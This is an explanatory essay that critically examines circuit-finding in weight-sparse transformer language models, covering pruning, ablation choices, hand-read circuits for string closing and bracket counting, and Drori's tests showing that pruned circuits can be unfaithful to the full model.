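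Senthil Kumar tested a different kind of specificity by training a model to concentrate one behaviour in a small circuit, then searching for circuits for all four behaviours in both the adapted and original models. The circuit for the chosen behaviour shrank by a median factor of between 2 and 16, while the others stayed the same size. This test is no substitute for measuring cross-task damage, because two behaviours can depend on the same edges even if training for one doesn't change the size of the other's circuit.

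### The 20 most important nodes

Drori tried to score his circuits by comparing them with the nodes that matter most in the full model. He defined a node's importance as the increase in task loss when that node is deleted, then calculated what fraction of the most important nodes (for example, the top 20) each circuit contained. All the circuits he looked at scored poorly.

He isn't convinced that this counts against the circuits. The important nodes they had missed often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, whether he used mean or zero ablation. He suspects that these nodes keep the model's activations in their normal range, much as a constant bias would. If so, they are like *H*, and a circuit for one task could reasonably leave them out.

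However, a constant node can't explain the scores under mean ablation, because fixing it at its average changes nothing. For mean ablation to hurt performance, the node must either vary between prompts or have a different value on the task than it has on average. Drori's explanation could still be right if these nodes make adjustments that differ between kinds of text. Replacing each node with its average over the task's own prompts would separate the effect of variation between prompts from that of a different value on the task. Measuring the node's importance on unrelated text would show whether it is specific to the task.

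The score also has two problems regardless of what the missing nodes do. It is based on deleting nodes one at a time, so, like attribution, it underrates nodes whose role other nodes can take over. It also limits how well a small circuit can score, because a small circuit can't contain many of the top 20 nodes. Drori's pronoun circuits had about 10 nodes under zero ablation, so even a perfect one would score at most about 50%.

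The poor scores are therefore weak evidence that the circuits are wrong. They show that the set of nodes whose deletion hurts performance most can differ greatly from a circuit found by pruning, and that either set can leave out nodes that matter.

### Near-zero drops in a GPT-2-sized model

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues applied both tests to a weight-sparse model that they had trained as a comparison for their own method. For each prompt, they subtract the average logit of the wrong answers from the average logit of the right ones. The mean of this margin over all prompts is *Q*, and the two scores are

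sufficiency = *Q*(only the circuit kept) / *Q*(unpruned model)

necessity drop = *Q*(unpruned model) − *Q*(circuit deleted)

For example, if the unpruned model has a margin of 4, the circuit alone has 3.6 and the model without the circuit has 0.5, then sufficiency is 0.9 and the necessity drop is 3.5. The drop is measured in logits, not as a share of the original margin, so a model that barely does the task tends to have a small drop even if its performance depended entirely on the circuit. If its original margin is only 0.2, losing all of it gives a drop of 0.2.

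The weight-sparse model has the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 768 residual channels, and has 26.77 million nonzero weights in its attention and MLP blocks. The comparison model is GPT-2 Small itself, with the weight matrices in those blocks rewritten as products of sparse matrices with almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights. After some fine-tuning, its loss on web text is about the same, 3.44 compared with 3.45.

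The weight-sparse model and the rewritten GPT-2 gave broadly comparable results on two tasks, completing a range of years and choosing a gendered pronoun. On the other two, docstring completion and indirect object identification, the necessity drop in the weight-sparse model was close to zero or negative (a negative drop means the model did better without the circuit). The rewritten GPT-2 had useful circuits for all four tasks.

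The set-up differs from Gao and colleagues' in several ways, so this may not be a failed replication of their necessity result. About 68% of the model's weights are zero, compared with 99.9% in their sparsest models, and it has no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also evaluated it after 2.9 billion of a planned 5 billion training tokens, while the schedule was still removing weights.

The choice of candidate nodes may matter even more. In the weight-sparse model, a circuit could include only MLP neurons, not attention or residual channels. But the known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification consists of attention heads. For the docstring task, Senthil Kumar cites a 2023 study in which Heimersheim and Janiak found a circuit in a transformer with no MLP blocks. Deleting neurons leaves the attention heads running, so one would expect a small drop on these two tasks if the heads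 do most of the computation. The rewritten GPT-2 also had candidates in its attention blocks.

It is also unclear whether the weight-sparse model could do these two tasks even before pruning, since Yan and colleagues don't report its margins at that stage. They trained it only on educational web pages, which may contain few Python docstrings. The rewritten model started from a pretrained GPT-2 and could have inherited the necessary skills.

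Finally, Yan and colleagues chose nodes by attribution instead of learning masks. They multiplied each node's activation by the gradient of the margin, counted negative products as zero, averaged over the training prompts and kept the nodes with the highest scores. The product estimates the effect of setting a node to zero, but the necessity test sets it to its average. A node with an activation of 5 on every prompt and a gradient of 1 gets a score of 5, but setting it to its average changes nothing because the average is also 5. A circuit made up only of such nodes would have a necessity drop of zero. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same ranking worked on the rewritten GPT-2.

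The result is therefore a reason for caution about picking neurons by attribution in a moderately sparse model, but it provides very little evidence about Gao and colleagues' circuits. A closer replication would include attention and residual channels, use learned masks, and start by checking that the unpruned model can do each task.

### Necessary for one reason and sufficient for another

The effect of deleting a node depends on the node's role in the full model, but the circuit's ability to do the task alone depends on the role that node has in the pruned model. The two tests don't require these roles to be the same.

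Suppose a neuron *K* adds together a signal for double quotes and a signal for single quotes. In the full model, *K* is 1 inside either kind of string, and the model uses it to detect that a closing quote is due, while other nodes indicate which type. If pruning replaces the single-quote signal with an average value of 0.05, *K* becomes 1.05 inside double quotes and 0.05 inside single quotes, so the pruned model can use *K* to choose the type of closing quote. *K* is necessary because the full model stops closing strings without it, but the circuit is sufficient because pruning has made *K* distinguish the quote types, which it didn't do in the full model.

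A stronger test is to change one piece of information inside the model and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Any sufficiently harmful deletion can pass a necessity test, but random damage is unlikely to produce the predicted answer. Senthil Kumar ran this test on indirect object identification, using Wang and colleagues' account of which information certain heads carry and how it affects the choice of name. Swapping this information between paired prompts changed the answer as predicted in 93% of pairs for the condensed circuit, compared with 3% for a random set of the same size. The same swap worked in only 64.5% of pairs in the unmodified model, so the condensed circuit fits the published explanation better than the original model.

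## Reading a circuit by hand and predicting the full model's errors

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to predict which new prompts the full model will get wrong, and then run the model on them. Predicted errors are better tests than predicted right answers, because a model trained on Python will close most strings and lists correctly whatever mechanism it uses. The false circuit in the three-node network passed every mean-ablation test, but it would fail this test on any prompt whose two strings use the same kind of quote.

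Gao and colleagues read three circuits by hand and report predictions of the full model's errors for one of them. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are closer to best cases than to typical ones. They spent a researcher-day on each, which included checking their descriptions of nodes by patching activations. According to *circuit sparsity*, the notes on OpenAI's released models, the string-closing circuit comes from an older model that was trained at several levels of sparsity at once and has 118 million parameters, including those that are zero. The other two circuits come from a model with 475 million.

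### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit works in two steps, one in the first MLP block and one in the attention block of layer 10.

As OpenAI describes it, the model starts with one residual channel for double quotes and another for single quotes. Two MLP neurons read these channels and write to two more. One of the new channels is positive for both opening tokens, so Gao and colleagues call it a quote detector. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, and they call it a quote type classifier. If *d* and *s* are the strengths of the double-quote and single-quote signals, the detector is roughly *d* + *s* and the classifier is roughly *d* − *s*.

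The attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value, and its query is the same positive number on every prompt. Suppose this gives the opening token a score of 6 and each of the 19 other tokens 0. The opening token then gets an attention weight of e^6 / (e^6 + 19), or about 0.96. If its value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head writes +0.96 or −0.96 to a residual channel at the last token. The final matrix turns this into a higher logit for the matching closing quote.

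OpenAI counts five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel, which makes nine. Counting the query and key separately makes ten nodes. The detector and the classifier each count twice, because the MLP block writes them and the attention block reads them, which brings the total to 12. Of the 9 edges, three are presumably in the attention block (into the key, into the value and out of the value), and the other six connect the neurons to the channels they read and write. The query needs no edge if it is constant.

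The circuit's main components have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A single neuron in a dense model with 2,048 residual channels would have 4,096 edges. Because there are only 41 edges to follow, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

They also tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so a constant preserves about 82% of what the query contributes. That supports treating the query as constant, though the remaining 18% suggests that it varies usefully on some text.

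The explanation of the channel that the head writes to also holds on ordinary code. In the documents that Gao and colleagues show, the channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. They say they picked this node because it was unusually clean, and that some other nodes in the circuit do not have a single meaning on general code.

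The drawn circuit doesn't explain why the channel returns to zero after a string closes. The opening token is still in the context with the same key and value, so the head should keep copying its type. Something outside the drawing must turn the signal off. Some of the 32 unused edges might do this, or the limit on how many activations can be nonzero might remove what is left of the signal.

This suggests a test that Gao and colleagues don't report. Suppose one line contains `print('yes')` and the next starts with `print("no`. Both opening tokens have the same key, so the drawn head would give them equal weight, and their values would cancel. If the drawn circuit were the whole mechanism, the model would have no preference between the two closing quotes. Code like this is so common that the full model probably gets it right, in which case the drawing omits whatever makes the model favor the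 more recent quote. Gao and colleagues say they are confident in the mechanism on their own task prompts, and the evidence supports that narrower claim better than a general account of how the model closes strings.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the model chooses between `]` for a flat list and `]]` for a nested one by counting opening brackets, then applying a threshold.

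The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in layer 2 adds these together, which makes it active at every opening bracket. The attention head that it belongs to has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so it gives every token equal weight. Its output is therefore an average over the context:

depth signal = *a* × *b* / *n*

where *a* is the value channel's activation at a bracket, *b* is the number of opening brackets and *n* is the number of tokens so far. The head writes this average to a residual channel that Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth".

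A head in layer 4 turns the depth signal into a yes-or-no answer, using the signal as its query. This model also has attention sinks. A sink is a learned number that takes a share of a head's attention without contributing any value, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. If all *n* tokens have the same score *z*, their combined weight is

*w* = *n* × e^*z* / (*n* × e^*z* + e^sink)

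As *z* rises from far below the sink to far above it, *w* rises from near 0 to near 1, and the head's output goes from almost nothing to a positive value that favours `]]`. Small changes in depth near the threshold can therefore switch the answer.

The table below uses hypothetical numbers, with *z* = 200 × *b* / *n* and a sink of 18.

| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Score *z* | Weight *w* | Answer |
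|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.01 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0.99 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 24 | 16.7 | 0.86 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 10 | 0.01 | `]` (wrong) |

The last two rows show that the head in layer 2 can't distinguish a bracket in a comment from one that opens a list, or a nested list in a long context from a flat list in a short one.

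### A misleading comment and a long list

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions. For the first, they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of five numbers, and the model closed the list with `]]`. They show only this prompt and give no success rate. They also don't specify whether this model was pruned, though they say they used the unpruned model for the second prediction.

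For the second, they gave the full model nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists got longer, the depth signal and the model's probability of the right answer both fell, until the model predicted `]` instead of `]]`.

The size of the fall also looks plausible. On the published plot, the axis for the depth signal runs from 0.275 down to 0.100, a drop of less than threefold. The head averages over the whole context, including any code before the list. If it averaged over the list alone, going from 5 elements to 70 would reduce the signal by a factor of 14. If each element takes two tokens, about 60 tokens of earlier code would explain the smaller drop.

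The long-list result is more convincing than the stray-bracket result. Someone who knew nothing about the circuit might guess that a stray bracket could confuse a small model, but would be less likely to guess that lengthening a nested list would make the model treat it as flat. Still, small models often get worse on long inputs, and two quantities that both fall with length will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

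A few more prompts would help distinguish averaging from a general weakness on long inputs. If the model averages, it should still close long flat lists correctly, because dilution only pushes the answer further towards `]`. A misleading comment should also lose its effect if enough harmless code follows it. With the numbers in the table, two opening brackets in 40 tokens give `]`, which is right for a flat list, so the two errors would cancel. Restoring the depth signal on a long nested list to its usual value on a short one should make the model output `]]` again. Gao and colleagues report none of these tests, but all should be easy to run on the released model.

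Gao and colleagues describe the misleading brackets in the comment attack as unmatched, but nothing in the drawn circuit subtracts a bracket when it closes. A comment containing `[1]` should therefore work about as well as one containing `[`. If it doesn't, the full model must have some way to cancel closed brackets that the drawing leaves out. Gao and colleagues also report that a node in this circuit has different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. That would be hard to achieve without cancelling closed brackets, since the brackets of a finished list stay in the context.

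### Dense models make the same error

Gao and colleagues conclude from the long-list attack's success on dense models that the weakness isn't unique to weight-sparse models, but the preprint gives no figures for the attack on dense models.

This is encouraging for using sparse models to learn about dense ones, but it makes the attack a weaker test of the circuit. Gao and colleagues don't report finding an averaging circuit in the dense models. Those models may use one, or they may fail for a more ordinary reason, such as having seen few long nested lists in training. That could also explain some of the sparse model's errors. The drop in the depth signal is evidence for averaging, but it comes only from the sparse model.

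They also tested a label on a dense model more directly. They trained a 4-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. They found a channel in the sparse model that carries the quote type, much like the one in the string-closing circuit. They gave the models a prompt with a double-quoted string, moved that channel towards its single-quote value and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel for lines that should end in a colon also worked, though less well.

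So the label "quote type" correctly predicted what would happen when the dense model's activations changed. But this sparse model was trained to match this particular dense model, so the result is weak evidence about whether a sparse model trained separately, like the one with the bracket-counting circuit, works the same way as a dense one.

### What the bracket drawing leaves out

The drawing of the bracket-counting circuit, which its caption calls simplified, has 7 nodes and 4 edges. In the text, Gao and colleagues count 6 channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. They left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. Someone starting from the network instead of the drawing would have a lot to rule out among these 1,500 edges before finding the 4 in the drawing.

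Gao and colleagues could leave out the parts in layers 3 and 7 because they rescaled two of the remaining nodes by hand. They amplified layer 2's write to the depth channel to make up for layer 3, and another write to make up for the final MLP block. Rescaling lets the person reading the circuit merge several similar nodes into one stronger node, which the pruning algorithm can't do.

Rescaling can hide the fact that a node has more than one use. Suppose layer 2 writes *d*, the depth, to a channel, and layer 3 adds 2*d* + *e*, where *e* indicates whether the code is inside a dictionary. If none of the task prompts contains a dictionary, *e* is always zero and the channel's total is 3*d*. If the reader deletes layer 3's write and triples layer 2's, the total is still 3*d*, so the circuit does the task just as well. But the drawing now shows a channel that carries only depth, whereas the full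 model also uses it for dictionaries. This sharing is superposition, which sparse training should reduce.

No test on the task prompts could reveal this, because *e* is zero on all of them. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the linear replacement for layer 3's write on the pretraining data. A linear function of *d* can reproduce 2*d* but not *e*, so if *e* mattered, the loss would rise. The replacement raised the loss by about 82% less than setting layer 3's write to zero did. They also replaced the final MLP block's output with a linear function, which raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, about 78% less than the 0.000269 from zeroing that output.

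One head in layer 3 runs essentially the same circuit as the head in layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result. The values that the two layers write to the depth channel are highly correlated, both on the task and on general code.

This is good evidence that the deleted parts mostly repeat or amplify an existing signal, but it doesn't rule out a second, rare use. As with the query of the string-closing head, a tiny average increase in loss could come from much worse predictions on a few tokens.

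The long-list attack also supports the simplification. It worked on the full model, with layers 3 and 7 running normally. If those layers corrected for context length, the attack should have failed.

### A partly understood circuit

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. Gao and colleagues are more tentative about this circuit, saying they believe the model uses the two-step method described earlier, copying the variable's name and later searching for it. The first head attends to recent tokens, so it picks up a name that appears just before `set()` or `""`. Together, the two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels.

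| Circuit | Components counted | Their edges to the whole network | Could someone trace it without the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | perhaps with difficulty |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | probably with difficulty |

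OpenAI says that partial explanations like the one for variable types still predict the model's behaviour, but the paper reports no tests of this circuit on new prompts. A program with two variables, such as `current = set()` followed by `other = ""`, would test it. If the later head matches variable names, the model should continue `current` with `.add` even though the string is more recent. If the head only finds the nearest `set()` or `""`, the model should continue with `+=`. The task can't distinguish these possibilities as long as each prompt has only one such variable, and because the name is always the same, a circuit could pass without matching names.

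### Replacing each activation with one of two values

A label such as "quote detector" suggests that a node is either on or off. Gao and colleagues' step-function test, described earlier, bears on such labels. It replaces every activation *x* in a circuit with one of two fixed values:

new value = *l* if *x* is below (*l* + *r*) / 2, and *r* otherwise

For example, if *l* is 0 and *r* is 2, activations of 0.1, 1.8 and 2.6 become 0, 2 and 2.

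To choose starting values for a node, the search tries cut-offs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest activation to its highest. For each cut-off, it averages the activations on either side to get *l* and *r*, and it keeps the pair that reduces performance least. The team then gradually changes the nodes from their normal behaviour to a hard step and measures the final task loss.

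The circuits all start at a loss of 0.15. Judging by the plot's colour scale, the average loss after the replacement was between about 0.25 and 0.50, depending on the model. The probability given to the right answer therefore fell from 0.86 to between 0.78 and 0.61. Two states per node are not enough in general, although the circuits still did better than a coin flip between the two answers. Gao and colleagues say that the replacement often works for a task, so the average probably combines tasks where the loss rises very little with others where it rises a lot. This result is also their evidence that the circuits satisfy causal scrubbing's interchangeability condition on only some tasks.

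The paper doesn't report results for individual nodes, so the test doesn't settle whether the quote detector is a simple on-off signal. The quote type classifier might pass even though it has at least three states. With only two values, it would have to give every ordinary token the value for one of the two quote types. That would do little harm in this circuit, because the head hardly attends to those tokens, but it could affect anything else that reads the channel.

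A node's meaning can also depend on the sign of its activation. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announce a public viewer for the MLP neurons in one of OpenAI's sparse models, with labels written by a language model. In their example, a neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones are on the function `sorted`, so the viewer labels the two directions separately. They warn that the work has not been fully validated.

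Gao and colleagues argue that some nodes are understandable even though two values can't describe them. For example, some attention keys grow steadily through the context, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. The depth signal in the bracket-counting circuit also needs more than two values. Describing it as "opening brackets per token" predicts the error on long lists, whereas the more natural description, "nesting depth", implies that the length of a list wouldn't matter.

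## Comparing the pruned circuit with the model it came from

A label such as "quote detector" may describe a node in the pruned model, in the full model or in both, depending on which model's activations the researcher looked at. Drori compared the pruned and full models in four ways and found a mismatch each time. His weight-sparse models have two layers and between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and he set deleted nodes to zero.

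### A circuit for a nonsense task

In the ordinary pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". Drori kept this kind of prompt but changed the correct answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruned model then had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when".

Pruning brought the loss on this task below 0.05 with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the ordinary task. A loss below 0.05 means that the circuit gives the right word a probability above 0.95, scored against the whole vocabulary, even though a good model of English would not predict that word.

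The search can't change any weights, so it has to build the circuit from parts the model already has. The full model must represent the name's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it has nodes that raise or lower the scores of "is" and "when" for use in other sentences. The search presumably connects the gender representation to these nodes by deleting whatever normally outweighs that connection. If Drori placed his masks where Gao and colleagues did, his narrowest sparse model has 8,192 masks for residual reads and writes alone, which give the search about 10^85 ways to choose 30 nodes.

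A small circuit with a low loss is therefore not enough to show that the full model does the task, let alone that it uses the circuit's method.

The nonsense circuit had to be three times larger, which is somewhat reassuring. There are fewer than 10^33 ways to choose 10 of those 8,192 nodes, so the search succeeded on the real task with far fewer possible circuits to choose from, probably because training had already built most of the mechanism. But this is only one nonsense task, and "is" and "when" may be unusually easy or hard to get the model to output. Repeating the test with many random pairs of words would show how often a circuit of only 10 nodes is enough for a nonsense task.

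The task still depends on gender, so it isn't complete nonsense. The ten names can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, only one of which follows gender. Using some of the other divisions would test whether the search can also produce a circuit that makes a distinction the model never learned.

Gao and colleagues do prune for behaviours that the full model has, and they check that deleting the circuit destroys the behaviour. The nonsense circuit couldn't pass that check, because the full model can't do this task. But the check is much less useful when the full model can do the task and pruning finds a different way of doing it.

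The result also makes it hard to set a size threshold below which a circuit is probably real. Drori's nonsense circuit, found with zero ablation, was smaller than his mean-ablation circuits for the real pronoun task, so each ablation method would need its own threshold.

### Masks on networks with random weights

Drori had reason to be suspicious of learned masks. He cites findings that masking can give good performance on vision tasks even when the network's weights are random. Zhou and colleagues (2019) and Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) showed this by leaving the weights at their random starting values and learning only which ones to keep. According to *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), Amid and colleagues developed such methods further in 2022.

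For example, suppose a neuron should multiply its input by 0.37, and the input can reach it through 20 random weights. Keeping a subset of these weights multiplies the input by the subset's sum. There are about a million subsets, so one almost certainly has a sum very close to 0.37. Learning the mask is then a kind of training, even though no weight changes.

This is a stronger claim than Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, the hypothesis that a random dense network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network after being trained on their own. In the random-mask results, the subnetwork works without any such training.

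A commenter on Drori's post confused the two, and objected that being able to find a usable screw among enough random scraps of metal doesn't mean a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. Drori pointed out the difference and the commenter conceded. The objection is still partly right, because finding working circuits in random networks doesn't make every circuit in a trained network an accident. It is more useful to ask how much easier working circuits are to find after training.

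The obvious control is to run the same pruning on an untrained weight-sparse transformer. If the pronoun task took about 10 nodes there too, a 10-node circuit in the trained model would not be evidence of a learned mechanism. Drori doesn't report this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a related one, searching for readable features in three dense language models and in copies with random weights. In two of the random copies, none of 175 candidates reached the required score, and in the third 11 did. A second search, without labels, returned one feature from 600 attempts, which responded to unrelated words. Readable features therefore seem to require training, but a learned mask has much more freedom than a search for individual features, so the result may not apply to pruned circuits.

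Accidents should be rarer in weight-sparse models than in the vision networks, for two reasons. First, the vision work masked individual weights, whereas Drori masked whole nodes, which leaves fewer choices to search over. Second, sparse embeddings make coincidences rarer. In a dense random embedding, the chance that a channel has one sign for all five male names and the other for all five female names is 1 in 512. A model with 1,024 channels would have about two such channels by chance, even if it had learned nothing about gender. If only 1 embedding weight in 64 is nonzero, most channels are zero for all ten names, and the circuit would need roughly one channel per name.

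A small circuit could still memorise ten names, so ten may be too few. Testing the finished pronoun circuit on other names would show whether it detects gender or has only memorised the list.

### A head that no longer looks for the name

One of Drori's pronoun circuits uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token gets the same score and the head attends to all of them equally.

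The circuit still works because its two value nodes are strongly active on names and hardly active anywhere else. One is negative on male names and the other on female names. Averaging their activations over the prompt gives a weak signal from the name and almost nothing from the other words.

Drori says the full model couldn't use this method. Presumably the other tokens have larger values there, and the head has to attend mostly to the name to keep them out of its output. The hypothetical numbers below are for a seven-token prompt with a male name, where a negative output favours "he".

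| Model | Value at the name | Sum of the other six values | Attention | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | −4 | +6 | 94% on the name, 1% on each other token | −3.7 ("he") |
| Full model, if attention were uniform | −4 | +6 | equal | +0.3 ("she") |
| Pruned model | −4 | 0 | equal | −0.6 ("he") |

In this example, the full model needs the attention pattern to get the right answer. Pruning removes the pattern, but also the values that made it necessary. The remaining signal is weak, but normalisation can magnify it.

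The pronoun head's uniform attention is suspicious because the head doesn't attend uniformly in the full model. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting head also averages over the context, but it does so in the full model too.

Each prompt contains only one name, so the task doesn't test how the model chooses between names, and the circuit omits that step. If the aim is to find where the model stores gender, the circuit can still reasonably be defended as having the right head and the right information. That defence is poor if the aim is to explain how the model chooses a pronoun, because the circuit and the full model would probably behave differently if a prompt contained a second name. In "when leo ran to the beach with mia," the circuit would give both names equal weight and their contributions would roughly cancel, while the full model could still favour one of them.

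Switching to mean ablation might not restore the missing step. If pruning deletes all of a head's key nodes, each key channel takes the same average value at every token, so the attention scores are still equal. The search would keep the keys only if removing them raised the task loss enough.

### Nodes that mean something else after pruning

Drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. In one circuit for the two-name task, a node in the first layer is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. In both models it is close to zero on all other words.

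Someone labelling this node would call it a male-name detector in the full model and a female-name detector in the pruned one, but the change may matter less than the labels suggest. Suppose the node's value is +1 for male names and 0 for female names in the full model, and 0 and −1 in the pruned model. The difference is 1 in both models, so a later node that adds this value to its other inputs can distinguish the genders equally well. Pruning could cause this shift by deleting an earlier node that added 1 to the value for every name.

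A second example is harder to explain away. An attention output in the next layer is positive in the pruned model when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it directly lowers the score of "him" when it is positive. In the full model, its activation on the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't signal which pronoun is correct, even though that is its only role in the circuit.

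Drori found a similar case in the question-mark task, where an MLP output separates questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

Pruning can change a node's role because the node keeps its weights but loses many of its inputs. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) shows how large this effect can be in GPT-2. Removing the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 attention heads of the indirect object identification circuit in place. But the heads that normally copy the right name to the output now suppressed it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. The damage was much less obvious on general text, where the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average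 loss) was 74.6, compared with 140.1 for a model that had lost random attention heads.

Faumi didn't choose the neurons for their effect on the task, so the reversal was a side effect of deleting them. A search that minimises task loss can select deletions whose side effects reduce that loss. This makes Drori's examples less surprising and suggests similar ones are probably common in circuits found this way.

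Gao and colleagues' checks on the full model suggest that the quote-type and depth channels keep their roles there. These checks don't cover the nodes in the 17 circuits that the team didn't read by hand.

One could easily check every node by running both models on the same prompts and correlating each kept node's activations between them. The correlation would depend on which tokens are included. With the hypothetical values for the name detector, it is 1 over names alone. If each prompt has one name among seven tokens and the node is zero on the other six, it is 0.08 over all tokens. A low correlation would therefore be a reason to look at the node, but it wouldn't prove that the node's role had changed.

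### Two names of the same gender

The fourth test checks whether the circuit and the full model give the same answers on slightly different prompts. For the two-name task, Drori pruned only on prompts with names of opposite genders, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can get these prompts right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The three-node network with two quoted strings has the same ambiguity.

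He then tested the circuits on prompts where both names had the same gender, so the two rules give different answers. The full model, which had 3,072 residual channels, gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81 on these prompts, compared with 0.89 on the opposite-gender ones. It must have relied mainly on the first name, since the second-name rule would have been wrong every time.

Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the starting values of the masks and the order of the data, and 77 of the runs reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, their scores have a large spike at zero, which means many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. He doesn't give the exact number, but says pruning often found only the second-name rule.

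A little algebra shows why either rule will do. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the genders of the first and second names, with +1 for female and −1 for male. If a head gives the names attention weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and copies their genders, then on the prompts used for pruning, where *g*₂ = −*g*₁,

output = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*g*₁

Equal attention to the two names gives zero, so the circuit must attend more to one of them. The output has the right sign if that is the first name and the reversed sign if it is the second, but the circuit can use later nodes to reverse the sign again. The task loss does not favour the first solution over the second.

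The second-name rule may also be a small part of what the full model does. Suppose the first name adds *a* to the right pronoun's lead and the second name adds *b* when the genders differ and subtracts *b* when they match. If every prompt had the average probability, the leads would be

*a* + *b* = ln(0.89 / 0.11) = 2.09

*a* − *b* = ln(0.81 / 0.19) = 1.45

which gives *a* = 1.77 and *b* = 0.32. The averages hide differences between prompts, so this is only a rough guide, and the drop from 0.89 to 0.81 could have other causes. But it fits a model that depends mostly on the first name and slightly on the second. A loss of 0.15 requires a lead of about 1.82, so a circuit that used only the second name would have to magnify its effect almost sixfold. The circuit would then contain a real piece of the model, but would still be a very misleading account of how the model chooses the pronoun.

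The prompts were ambiguous, and more careful task design would reduce this problem without fully solving it. Adding same-gender prompts would rule out the second-name circuit, and Gao and colleagues' tasks are mostly less exposed to the problem because the two prompts in a pair often differ in only one detail. But researchers can only add prompts for the alternatives they have thought of. The full model's activations on the original prompts already contain evidence about which name the model uses, and the pruning objective does not use that evidence.

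Two runs that differ only in their seed can both meet the target and then behave in opposite ways on new prompts, so a researcher who read only one circuit could be confident in either rule, depending on the seed. Running more attempts and keeping the smallest circuit would help only if the right rule also needed fewer nodes.

### Freezing the normalisation scales

If unfaithful circuits depend on magnifying weak signals, freezing the normalisation scales at the full model's values should help. In the model with 3,072 channels, the circuits Drori found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts than those from ordinary pruning. But in a model with 1,024 channels, freezing the scales made the circuits generalise worse, which surprised him.

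Magnification therefore can't be the whole problem. Freezing the scales makes it harder to build a circuit from a weak signal, but both rules still give the right answers on the pruning prompts. A circuit could also meet the target by including more of the nodes that carry the second name's gender.

The difference between the two models may also be partly due to luck. Drori tuned the pruning settings for each model and task, then used the best settings for all 100 runs. As he points out, those settings may have happened to favour the right rule in one model but not the other, so the 100 runs are less independent than they look. Tuning each model several times, with fewer seeds per tuning, would better estimate how often pruning finds the wrong rule.

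### Pruning or sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that his results are weak evidence on whether sparse training is promising. This seems right, because a weight-sparse model could contain a small, faithful circuit that the search misses because an unfaithful one has fewer nodes. But the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones depends on the same kind of search. If shortcuts are easier to find in sparse models, some of the difference in size comes from the shortcuts.

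Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning by testing individual weights in Drori's models.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, mainly because Drori used zero ablation. Mean ablation can in principle lead to the same kinds of failure, but perhaps less often, since the extra nodes in Drori's mean-ablation circuits might include the missing queries and keys.

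The effect of the ablation method also seems to vary between set-ups. A commenter on Drori's post wrote that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits than zero ablation in their team's experiments. Repeating the four tests with mean ablation over the pretraining data would show how much the failures depend on the ablation method, and the released Python models would be well suited to this. Gao and colleagues wrote their defence of mean ablation before Drori's tests, and the abstract in the ICML record doesn't discuss those tests.

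Drori studied only three tasks and two-layer models, and it is less clear how much that matters. More layers give the search more nodes to combine into a shortcut. But a more capable model might have a cleaner mechanism for such simple tasks, which would make the faithful circuit easier to find.

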